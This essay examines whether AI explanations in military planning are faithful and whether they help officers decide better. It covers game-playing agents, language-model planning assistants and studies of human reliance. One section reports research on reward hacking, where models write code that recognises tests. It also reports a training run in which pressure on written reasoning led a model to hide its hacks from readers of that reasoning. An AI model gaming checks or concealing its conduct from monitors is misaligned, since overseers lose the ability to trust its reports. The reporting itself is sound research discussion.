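Erasing the watermark is a way of explaining the model, because it shows whether the decision changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. The result is a counterfactual about the model, such as "without the watermark, the label would have been *truck*". Anyone with access to the model can test this claim directly, which they can't do with a score.

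A counterfactual explanation still describes only the model. The detector's output falls to zero if B reads 3 instead of 2 while A stays at 3. But a stronger wind would raise both readings and leave the output at 1, so changing B alone creates a situation that the weather can't produce. Haufe and colleagues therefore include counterfactual explanations in their list of affected methods.

CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) was the most direct attempt to give soldiers explanations of this kind. Charles River Analytics led the project with Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and Roth Cognitive Engineering. It was part of DARPA's explainable AI programme, under a four-year contract worth almost $8 million. The company's summary, *CAMEL*, starts with the leader of a small unit who must defend a position with the help of an unmanned vehicle. The AI that controls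 the vehicle does well on average but sometimes makes baffling and catastrophic mistakes, so the leader needs to know when to rely on it.

### An agent with no strategy to explain

The project worked with reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. One test was the Atari game *Amidar*, which is a bit like *Pac-Man*. The player scores by travelling along the lines of a grid and loses if they touch one of five enemies.

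Agents played this game well. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested what the agents had learned, using a copy of the game in which they could change one thing at a time. When they filled in a single line segment before the start, the agent was slightly closer to finishing the level, but its score fell to about a tenth of what it had been. When they moved the starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it.

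The altered games were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained on boards with filled segments reached 77% of the normal score, and agents trained with varied starting positions reached 90%. But the original agent always started in the same place and its enemies moved on a fixed timetable, so it could do well by more or less memorising a sequence of moves.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) reports that, to people watching, the agent seemed to hide until enemies had passed and to dodge into nearby levels. Yet when the researchers removed an enemy, which should have made the game easier, the agent did worse. It had been using the enemies as a signal for what to do next, rather than avoiding them.

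This is a problem for any explanation method. If someone asks why the agent turned left, the faithful answer is roughly that it turns left whenever the screen looks like this. There is no general reason for the turn, such as avoiding the enemy. An explanation that gave one would be false, and it would lead the user to expect the agent to avoid enemies in situations where it doesn't.

The fault lay in the training. Witty and colleagues reduced it by starting each practice game with 50 random moves, which almost doubled the agent's score on the altered boards. Training for longer didn't help and may have made the agent slightly more rigid.

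The CAMEL researchers responded by explaining instead whether the agent was in a familiar situation. Their display plotted the gap between the agent's estimate of its future score and the score it went on to get, and how different the current screen was from anything in its training. A short text explained the plot. The display also showed what would happen if someone added a line, filled one in or moved the player. The border was green if the agent would still get more than 75% of its usual score and red if it would not.

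This is arguably more useful to a soldier than a reason. A small-unit leader who learns that the AI has never seen a situation like the current one knows not to rely on it. But the researchers calculated the error in the estimates by playing the game to the end, which isn't possible during a real operation.

In a test with 18 people, half watched the agents with this display and half without. On a five-point scale, people with the display gave higher ratings for acceptance (4.02 against 2.67) and trust (3.32 against 2.6). Druce and colleagues say in their abstract that both increases were statistically significant, but in their own test only the increase in acceptance was. A difference in trust this large would arise by chance 5.8% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. People with the display were hardly any better at predicting how the agents would perform.

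Even the result for acceptance is weak evidence. The questions were about whether the interface helped people understand how the agent would perform in different conditions, and only one of the two interfaces showed different conditions. People with the display also had about 15 minutes of training, while the others had less than five. It also isn't clear why more trust should count as a success. These agents failed badly when someone filled in a line, so a good explanation should perhaps have lowered people's trust in them.

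The results were similar in a second study, in which 22 people worked with software that detects pedestrians in images. Their trust and acceptance rose, but they did not get better at predicting what the system would do.

### Marines in StarCraft II

CAMEL then moved to *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page from a public toolkit of explanation software, describes a map made for the project, on which a squad of marines defended a central base. A person could command the squad or hand it to an AI. In an after-action review, the software then explained to the person what the AI had done.

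The developers first turned the raw game data into quantities that people understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. They then trained a causal model on several hundred games to link these quantities to the AI's actions. To explain an action, the software looked for values of these quantities that would have changed the action. According to one explanation, the AI would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. In an example from Charles River Analytics, a user asks why the agent attacked and learns that it would have retreated if a certain enemy's health had been 50% higher.

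The causal model predicted the AI's actions with more than 99% accuracy in games it had not seen, but this doesn't show that the counterfactuals were true. Suppose the number of enemies in the top half and the total number of enemies nearly always rise together. A model could then predict the AI's moves almost perfectly from either number, even if the AI responds only to the total. The statement about the top half would be false despite the high accuracy. Predicting moves in observed games tests only what Pearl calls seeing, while the counterfactuals are about what he calls doing. A fair test would put a third enemy in the top half, remove one from the bottom half to keep the total the same, and run the AI again.

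Even if every counterfactual is true, there are far too many of them. With 20 yes-or-no quantities, there are 20 ways to change one, 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three, and many of these changes may reverse the decision. The agent that attacked might also have retreated if there had been one more enemy, two fewer marines, or a slightly healthier enemy together with a slightly weaker marine. The CAMEL team concluded that causal models can provide rich explanations, but it isn't always obvious how to present them.

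Miller's findings on contrastive questions suggest that an explanation should start from what the user expected. This is better than choosing the smallest change, because nobody can say whether one more enemy is a smaller change than 50% more health. If the leader expected a retreat, only changes that would have led to one matter. Among these, the software should prefer changes that could really happen and that the leader may know something about. In the convoy example, a change in the escort's effect, the cost of an attack or the cost of the escort could reverse the advice. A transport officer has a view on the cost of the escort and probably none on the other two, so an explanation for her should start with the escort's cost.

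In the project's final experiment, the agents had deliberate flaws, so people who followed every recommendation would do badly. Charles River Analytics reports that the results supported all of its major hypotheses. People found the explanations useful and understandable, and formed a more accurate picture of the agent. They followed its recommendations in situations where it did well but not where it did poorly, and they scored higher in the game.

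A commander needs to follow good advice and reject bad advice, so this is a much better measure than trust. The result is also better than the one from *Amidar*. However, the company is promoting its own product, and its summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any improvement. It would be unwise to rely on the result without those figures.

The team also reported that people formed wildly wrong ideas about how an AI worked, and that these ideas were often hard to change. The company calls them "folk theories" and warns that they can be dangerous. This is compatible with the reported improvement, since people's beliefs can become more accurate on average while some stay badly wrong. But a commander who has watched a tool for a week may already have an explanation of how it works, which a new explanation would have to displace.

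### Why build depots rather than barracks?

A group at the University of Melbourne had earlier tried causal explanations in *StarCraft II*. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), people drew a causal graph of the game by hand. Each arrow was tied to an action. For example, building a supply depot increased the number of depots, which allowed the agent to destroy more units and buildings. The software estimated the strength of these influences while the agent trained.

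The software answered questions such as "Why not build barracks?" by comparing the chains of effects from the chosen action and the alternative, then reporting the difference. Its answer here was that building a supply depot was more desirable because the agent had one depot, the best number was three, and more depots would help it reach its goal of destroying units and buildings. The software gave only the first and last steps because long chains would overwhelm people.

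The researchers showed recordings of the agent to 120 people, divided into four groups, and asked them to predict its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 9.0 |
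| Causal, in full detail | 10.2 |
| Causal, simplified | 10.9 |

The simplified causal explanations did significantly better than both no explanation and the list of relevant variables. The gain over no explanation was a modest 2.4 points, or a little more than one extra correct prediction in eight. The detailed version, which broke each action into smaller ones, was not significantly better than no explanation. No version significantly affected trust, and Madumal and colleagues suggested that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

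Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps in a simpler strategy game with 124 non-experts. Participants' understanding of the agent improved significantly only when they saw the maps together with bars showing what kinds of reward the agent predicted.

Madumal and colleagues explain an action by describing what it does in the game, and they assume that the agent chose it for that reason. This assumption is a weakness that the scores don't reveal. An agent that had memorised its moves, like the one in *Amidar*, would get much the same explanation for building a depot. That explanation would be a justification in Miller's sense, and it would probably mislead people as soon as the agent met a new situation. Someone must also draw the right graph in advance, which was feasible for a cut-down game with four actions and nine variables but would be much harder for a military campaign.

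*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) avoids the first weakness by analysing the calculation that produces the decision. Its method applies to Markov decision processes, the models of repeated decisions used to choose which of the two convoys should get the escort. It can identify whether a decision depended on the current situation, the rewards or the probabilities of what comes next. For today's convoy, it could show that the advice to send it alone depends on the value of tomorrow's ammunition. The method can be exact for problems with a fixed end date, but it needs a decision model that someone has written down.

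The Melbourne group later worked for Australia's defence science agency. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that people using an AI planner allocated resources better when they received explanations, but it gives no figures. A further three-year project dealt with maritime scenarios for intelligence analysts.

### Graphs learned from data

DARPA's programme ended in 2021, and its game-playing agents are small by current standards. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) replaces Madumal's hand-drawn graph with one that software learns from recordings of the agent. Experts still choose the quantities, such as the number of each side's workers and barracks. For each pair of quantities, the software estimates how a change in one affects the other, allowing for the rest, and draws an arrow if the effect is clearly above or below zero.

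In a small strategy game, the causal graphs predicted the agents' behaviour with 86% accuracy, compared with 80% for a decision tree, although the tree did better on a simple balancing task. Eight experienced players then predicted what would happen next in the game. They were right in all eight cases with the causal graphs and in four of eight with SHAP scores, even though the players with SHAP scores could also look back at earlier stages. Zhang and colleagues describe the player study as exploratory because it was too small for a proper statistical comparison.

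The researchers also make clear that the graphs are stand-ins for the agent's behaviour and don't recover its internal reasoning. The arrows depend on the assumption that the chosen quantities include everything relevant. They had to add elapsed time, or the software might have linked events only because they tend to happen at the same stage of a game. Omitting it would have been the same mistake as leaving the hour of travel out of the convoy records. In a game, the clock is always available and the designers know that it matters.

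## Can a language model's stated reasons be relied on?

The game-playing agents needed separate software to explain their moves. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write its own explanation for any plan it produces, and the explanation usually reads as if a competent staff officer had written it. Armed forces have begun to try these models as planning assistants, so it matters whether the written reasons are faithful or correct.

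### How a language model writes a plan

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next fragment is, given its instructions and what it has written so far, then picks one. It learns these probabilities by training on enormous amounts of text, and then by training that rewards good answers. The model produces both the plan and the reasons for it this way.

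Suppose an officer asks a model about tomorrow's convoy, and it replies, "Send an escort, because the fighters in this sector avoid armoured vehicles." The model could have written this without using anything the officer told it about the sector, because manuals and histories contain many sentences about escorts protecting convoys. If it would still recommend an escort after reading that these fighters hunt armoured vehicles, the stated reason isn't faithful. If the fighters really do hunt armoured vehicles, the reason isn't correct either. The officer can't detect either problem from the sentence alone, because it reads just as well in every case.

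Each new fragment of a model's text depends on the earlier ones, so its stated reasons can influence the plan only if it writes them first. Even then, the plan may depend mostly on something else in the instructions.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planning assistant of this kind from the US Army Research Laboratory. The assistant uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was given instructions and short excerpts from military doctrine but no further training. The commander supplies the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. The model returns plans within seconds, and the commander can ask for changes in plain English.

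The instructions include a template for the answer. The model has to begin with an overview explaining why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the other plans, and then write one order for each unit. Since the overview comes first, it may shape the orders. But the template calls for an explanation of why the plan is feasible, not a judgement of whether it is, so a bad plan will probably get a favourable explanation too.

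Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of *StarCraft II*, in which a task force had to cross a river and capture an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and had 10 deducted for each friendly unit lost or driven back across a bridge. The best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert, who controlled the units throughout the battle. COA-GPT's plans also led to more friendly losses than the other methods did, perhaps because each unit received a single order at the start. The researchers supplied some of the tactical insight through two fixed messages used to improve the plans, including an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's.

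None of these scores measures the quality of the overview. One sample plan, "Operation Multiple Bridges", proposed to secure several crossings and then make a concentrated attack, with mechanised infantry providing covering fire. But the game allowed only two kinds of order: move to a point and fight whatever the unit met, or attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit followed its order until the battle ended or a new plan arrived. The game had no order for covering fire, so the units could not fully carry out the plan in the overview. A commander who approved the overview would have approved something slightly different from what the units did.

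The enemy in this test was also unusually easy to plan against, because it moved to fixed positions and waited. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), which uses COA-GPT as a case study, warns that past experience can't be used to predict when an enemy will act unconventionally.

### Ten disguised battles

Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, tested language models' written analysis. They took ten scenarios from a company that makes miniature wargames and disguised them so that the models would have to reason about each battle rather than remember it. In the scenario based on the fighting at Salerno in 1943, the Americans became "Side A (Defenders)" and the Sherman became a "medium tank". The terrain, the ratio of forces and the conditions for victory stayed the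 same.

The researchers gave these scenarios to three language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) and to six officers. The officers were two newly commissioned second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years of service and two colonels with more than 32. Models and officers answered the same series of questions, in which they assessed both sides, proposed opening moves, wrote a debate among advisers, adapted the plan to a surprise such as a supply failure, and explained the result. They then criticised their own work in a final question that did not count towards the score.

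Two military annotators, who did not know whether a person or a model had written an answer, compared it with a list of about 30 facts about the battle. Precision is the share of a participant's claims that were right, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the participant stated. The overall score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On Salerno, o3 stated 26 of the 30 facts and made three false claims. Its precision was therefore 26/29, or 0.90, its recall was 26/30, or 0.87, and its F1 was 0.88. These are the averages for all ten scenarios:

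| Participant | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second captain | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 1 h 21 min |
| First colonel | 0.912 | 0.859 | 0.882 | 1 h 4 min |
| Second colonel | 0.917 | 0.841 | 0.876 | 58 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.874 | 55 seconds |
| o3 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.865 | 2.4 min |
| First captain | 0.895 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 1 h 45 min |
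| First lieutenant | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.849 | 2 h 40 min |
| Second lieutenant | 0.913 | 0.795 | 0.847 | 2 h 34 min |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.806 | 2.8 min |

(The last two officers in the table both held the rank of second lieutenant.)

The researchers also rated the quality of the reasoning, calling Claude "outstanding" at tracing consequences through several steps and the officers "moderate". The officers were better at judging terrain, including lines of sight and the use of chokepoints. Some questions suited a text generator. For example, one asked for a debate among a general, an economist, a diplomat and others, and the officers mostly gave a single view.

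Doumanas and colleagues conclude that language models can engage in "genuine causal reasoning" when people prompt them carefully. Their results show that the models could write a good analysis of a battle in about a minute, but they don't establish that the models reasoned causally.

All nine participants named the winner in all ten scenarios, so the descriptions probably made it obvious. The differences in F1 are small. Claude's score was 0.019 below the best officer's, which is about the effect of stating one more fact out of 30. The annotators initially disagreed about 28 of 315 facts, or nearly three per scenario. Doumanas and colleagues did no significance tests and say the comparison is only descriptive.

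Another concern is how the researchers chose which answers to score. Each model analysed each scenario five times, with no memory of earlier sessions, and the researchers scored only the fifth analysis. According to the paper, they chose the fifth run in advance, but also chose it because it had the most complete and coherent reasoning. Since the runs were independent, there is no reason to expect the fifth to be the best. If the researchers did select it for its quality, the models had an advantage over the officers.

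The standard of truth is also weaker than it looks. Doumanas and colleagues call all ten scenarios historical battles, but at least two never happened: a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany in 1977, and a Soviet advance in 1969 against local militias and NATO-backed paratroopers. The facts listed for these two must therefore have been imagined. To check the disguises, the researchers asked the models to identify the battles, and no model identified any correctly. This doesn't show that the disguises worked for the two fictional battles, since no model could have recognised them anyway.

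Even a real battle happens only once, so its history may show that reinforcements came late, but not whether the defenders would have won if the reinforcements had come on time. The scenarios also described terrain, supplies and timing, which some of the listed facts concerned, so participants could probably earn part of their score by repeating the briefing.

Above all, the study tested whether the models' explanations were correct, not whether they were faithful, because the scoring compared their claims with a list of facts rather than with whatever produced their answers. A model that picked the winner from the ratio of forces alone, and then described the terrain accurately, would have scored very well. All three models also date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

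### Remembering causes and working them out

Disguising the battles was sensible because a language model can answer many causal questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, using its training text. Doumanas and colleagues cite work by Kıcıman and others in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified causes better than traditional algorithms, which look for them in data. A language model can often guess the answer from the names of the variables. But the models' reasoning was inconsistent and depended heavily on the wording of the question.

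In a 2024 study, Chi and colleagues distinguished two levels of causal reasoning: retrieving causal knowledge absorbed in training, and working out a causal relationship that is new to the model. The models did markedly worse on CausalProbe-2024, a set of fresher questions, which led the researchers to conclude that the models mostly reasoned at the first level. Performance improved when the models were given general knowledge and reminded of their goal. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but new questions are still a good way to distinguish inference from memory.

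The day and night table from the convoy records suggests a harder test. An analyst should adjust for darkness, but should not adjust if the same numbers are instead split by whether fighters took up positions by the road. A tester could give a model both versions, state which event came first and replace the military terms with invented words. A model that had only learned to adjust for every third variable would get only the darkness version right.

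A model that passes this test can still give bad advice about a real convoy, because the tester gave it complete figures and the right order of events, and the officer may have neither.

### Changing the input and reading the reasons

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by changing something in the input. If the advice changes, they check whether the stated reasons mention the change to the input. A common method is to add a hint, such as a remark about which answer someone important prefers.

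Suppose a model is given the same convoy report 100 times and recommends an escort 40 times. A researcher then adds the line "The brigade commander favours an escort" and runs it another 100 times. The model now recommends an escort 90 times, so about 50 of those recommendations are due to the added line. If only 15 of the 90 explanations mention the commander's view, the explanations for at least 35 of those 50 recommendations omit their cause. Those explanations may still contain true statements about the road and the fighters.

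This hint is realistic because headquarters documents contain many signs of what the commander wants. A tool that followed those signs but cited the enemy as its reason would give the commander's own opinion back as if it were independent advice.

The repetition is necessary because a model's answers vary even without a hint. Doumanas and colleagues cite a study by Shrivastava and others in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave inconsistent answers in military crisis simulations even under identical conditions. A single changed answer after a hint is therefore little evidence that the hint caused the change.

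Researchers can also test a reason the model gives by changing the fact it cites. If the model recommends the dangerous road "because the bridge on the southern route is down", they can change the report it was given to say the bridge is open. If the advice stays the same, the bridge probably didn't matter, unless the model had another reason that was enough by itself. Researchers should therefore change the cited facts together as well as one at a time.

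An explanation that passes such tests may still be incomplete. It may include the commander's opinion but omit another factor that influenced the recommendation and that the testers didn't think to vary.

### When training hides the reasons

Training can make a model's explanations less faithful. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Models sometimes learn to pass the check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may write code that recognises the test.

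Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run separate from the company's products. The training process had access to the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on what the model wrote there. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

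If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the number of mentioned hacks fall from 89 to 80 and thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often, although we can't tell from one small run how strong the effect would be in other models.

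A military developer could create the same kind of pressure with good intentions. Suppose officers rate a tool's explanations and mark down any that give "staffs usually escort fuel trucks" as a reason, because habit is a poor one. The tool might then learn to write about the enemy instead, while still basing its recommendations on the habit.

Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, still has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, according to a benchmark created after the model's release. A model can therefore have this ability before anyone has measured it, which matters to anyone who monitors AI systems by reading what they write. The result doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro hides anything in normal use.

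### Machine-made plans against human ones

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI-generated plans directly in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies built the planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with military staff. The published accounts don't say which tools used language models.

In the first, the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. The second was about choosing weapons and aircraft for targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. But some of the AI plans had subtle errors and would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example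 of a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

The Air Force's own account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" after two weeks of development. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

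The third experiment, in September 2025, gave staff from the United States, Canada and Britain broader problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

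These figures compare the best tool with people in general, under conditions that were hard on the people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said it deliberately took staff outside their normal training and put them under stress. They had to absorb about 20 pages of material beforehand, and some forgot or misremembered it. The developers of the best tool had carefully reformatted the same material for their software. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

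The 97% figure also doesn't show that developers had fixed the problem with cloud. Henley says the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The results are good evidence that software can quickly produce many workable plans when people have prepared its data well, but weaker evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff working on familiar problems.

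The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that early results from a larger trial in May again showed much faster decisions, though analysis was still under way. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes a later trial in which a Space Force officer led a joint crew and researchers measured the operators' workload.

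### Checking the plan instead of the prose

An officer can tell from an infrared weapon's specifications and a weather forecast that it won't work through cloud, without knowing why the software chose it. The path in Fok's maze could also be checked without knowing why it was chosen.

Suppose a language model proposes that two armoured vehicles escort a convoy to a forward unit 150 km away and return the same night. Each vehicle carries 500 litres of fuel and burns 2 litres per kilometre. The round trip takes 600 litres per vehicle, so both will stop 50 km short of home unless they refuel at the forward unit, which is waiting for fuel. At 30 km/h, the trip takes ten hours, so if they leave at 22:00, they can't be back before 08:00, long after dawn. The model's explanation may describe the enemy's fear of armour well, but the plan still needs another 200 litres of fuel in total and a different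 timetable.

Software should do most of this checking. In the second Air Force experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need 100 hours to read the reasons for 6,000 of them, while a program can test them all for range, fuel and timing almost immediately. A program can also catch clerical errors like the one in COA-GPT's template, where the sample order for an aviation unit contains an infantry unit's identification number and so would send the wrong unit into battle.

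The checking program should be separate from the language model and use data from the original sources. If the model misread the vehicles' fuel capacity, a check based on the model's summary would repeat the mistake. Even a separate program will miss any constraint its developers left out. The infrared weapon would have passed a check of range, fuel and timing, because none of those depends on cloud.

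A plan that passes every check is feasible, but it may still be worse than the alternatives. A language model can explain the comparison in plain English, but a figure such as the escort's 10-point effect on the risk should come from a causal model whose assumptions and evidence the staff can inspect. If the language model generates the figure itself, the officer can't tell whether it is based on the records or is only plausible.

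## Do explanations help people decide better?

An officer may ignore a tool's sound estimate of what an escort would do, or follow an estimate that is wrong. Researchers test whether explanations make either mistake less likely by giving people advice with and without explanations and recording what they decide.

### Acceptance, understanding and good decisions

Some of these experiments measure how often people accept the advice, and some ask people whether they trust the tool or feel they understand it. Others count how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice, which is what a commander needs to know. An explanation can raise one of these measures without raising the others.

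Suppose a tool advises on 100 convoys, choosing each time between an escort and no escort, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Officers might respond to it like this:

| | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Checkable explanation | 68 | 2 | 70 | 86 |

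With the persuasive explanation, officers accept 90% of the advice, whether it is good or bad. They decide correctly slightly more often only because the tool is usually right, and they would have got 80 of 100 decisions right by accepting everything. If the tool were right only half the time, the same explanation would reduce right decisions from about 63 in 100 to 50.

The checkable explanation doesn't change how much advice the officers accept, but they are much better at choosing which advice to accept, and they make 86 right decisions. Measuring only acceptance would have made the persuasive explanation look better.

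Good advice can still be followed by a bad outcome. Suppose the tool advises an escort, the officer agrees, and fighters attack the convoy anyway, as they would one time in five. Fok and Weld point out that many studies would count this as relying on the AI too much, because they judge reliance by the outcome. They would rather call reliance appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person. This is the right standard for convoys, but it requires knowing how reliable both the tool and the officer are. Most experiments avoid the problem by using tasks with a definite answer, such as identifying which side an aircraft belongs to.

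People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a computer. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation in the form of feature scores did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were also unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. Similarly, people liked the CAMEL display for game-playing agents but hardly got better at predicting what the agents would do.

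Surveys of trust have the same limitation. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges judged hypothetical AI systems with varying features. They trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise and under some human control, and when international bodies oversaw it. These results help predict which tools officers will be willing to use, but not whether they will notice when a tool is wrong.

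### A replica of a targeting tool

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI tool used in real military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). Participants decided whether to approve strikes, some with information from the replica and others with information from human intelligence officers.

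Participants approved fewer strikes when the information came from the tool, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but he stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

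The study's abstract calls the extra information "explainable AI" features. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, says these were three points of source data shown with each strike in the second experiment. If so, the explanation gave evidence about the target but didn't describe how the software had weighed it or compare striking with waiting. Source data may be more useful to an officer than a list of feature scores, because she may know something about the sources.

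The finding shows whom people prefer to believe, not whether they catch mistakes. Suppose the tool and the human analysts each recommend the same 100 unlawful strikes, and participants approve 30 on the analysts' advice but only 20 on the tool's. They are warier of the tool, but they still miss 20 of its mistakes. If adding source data then raises approvals on the tool's advice to 30, the gap closes because participants approve ten more unlawful strikes.

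Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay suggests that the strikes had right answers to judge the approvals against. Without them, it is hard to say whether participants were too wary of the tool or not wary enough. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, but a soldier who approves fewer strikes on a machine's recommendation may have judged its accuracy correctly.

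The abstract also reports that the explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. That would be a better reason to provide explanations than higher approval. Researchers could test this claim by showing some participants source data that contradict the recommendation. A sharp fall in approvals would show that people were reading the data, while a rise as large as the one with supporting data would show that the mere presence of an explanation was reassuring them.

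Judging by the same reader's comment, the first experiment had no source data and the second had them throughout. If so, any other difference between the experiments could also have helped to close the gap. The reader also says that men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Better information about the target may do little to offset vengeful feelings.

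The study is fairly good evidence that military personnel don't automatically defer to AI, at least when answering a survey, but much weaker evidence that explanations help them decide better.

### Cadets who received wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) was designed to detect people following wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

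Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

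The main results cover the five easier aircraft, where all the features needed for a correct answer were at least partly visible. Across all cases, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, estimated with a statistical model, was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

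The cadets' advantage may be larger than it appears. With only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the same as guessing.

This may also explain the difference, since people who can recognise the aircraft need advice less than people who are guessing. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. They think military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that the study can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, and many people gained experience with AI in between.

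Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The paper reports that cadets in the experiment rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. These figures seem too high. The paper says it counted only advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals don't fit this description. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 cases. If 236 cadets each classified five easy aircraft and received AI advice on four ninths of them, there would be about 524 cases in total, including those where the advice agreed with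 the first answer.

So the totals probably include advice that agreed with the first answer. About 258 of the 516 recommendations would have been correct, and the researchers counted 229 of these as rejected. But in many of those 229 cases, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The experiment is good evidence that cadets seldom followed wrong advice, but it doesn't show how often they rejected advice that would have helped.

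Participants in this experiment received no explanation of the advice. The closest they got was a description of the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions or still being tested and trained. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read the first description. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them, and the public responded to neither factor.

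In this experiment, one sentence about testing changed what cadets did, even though it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, so it is important that such sentences are true.

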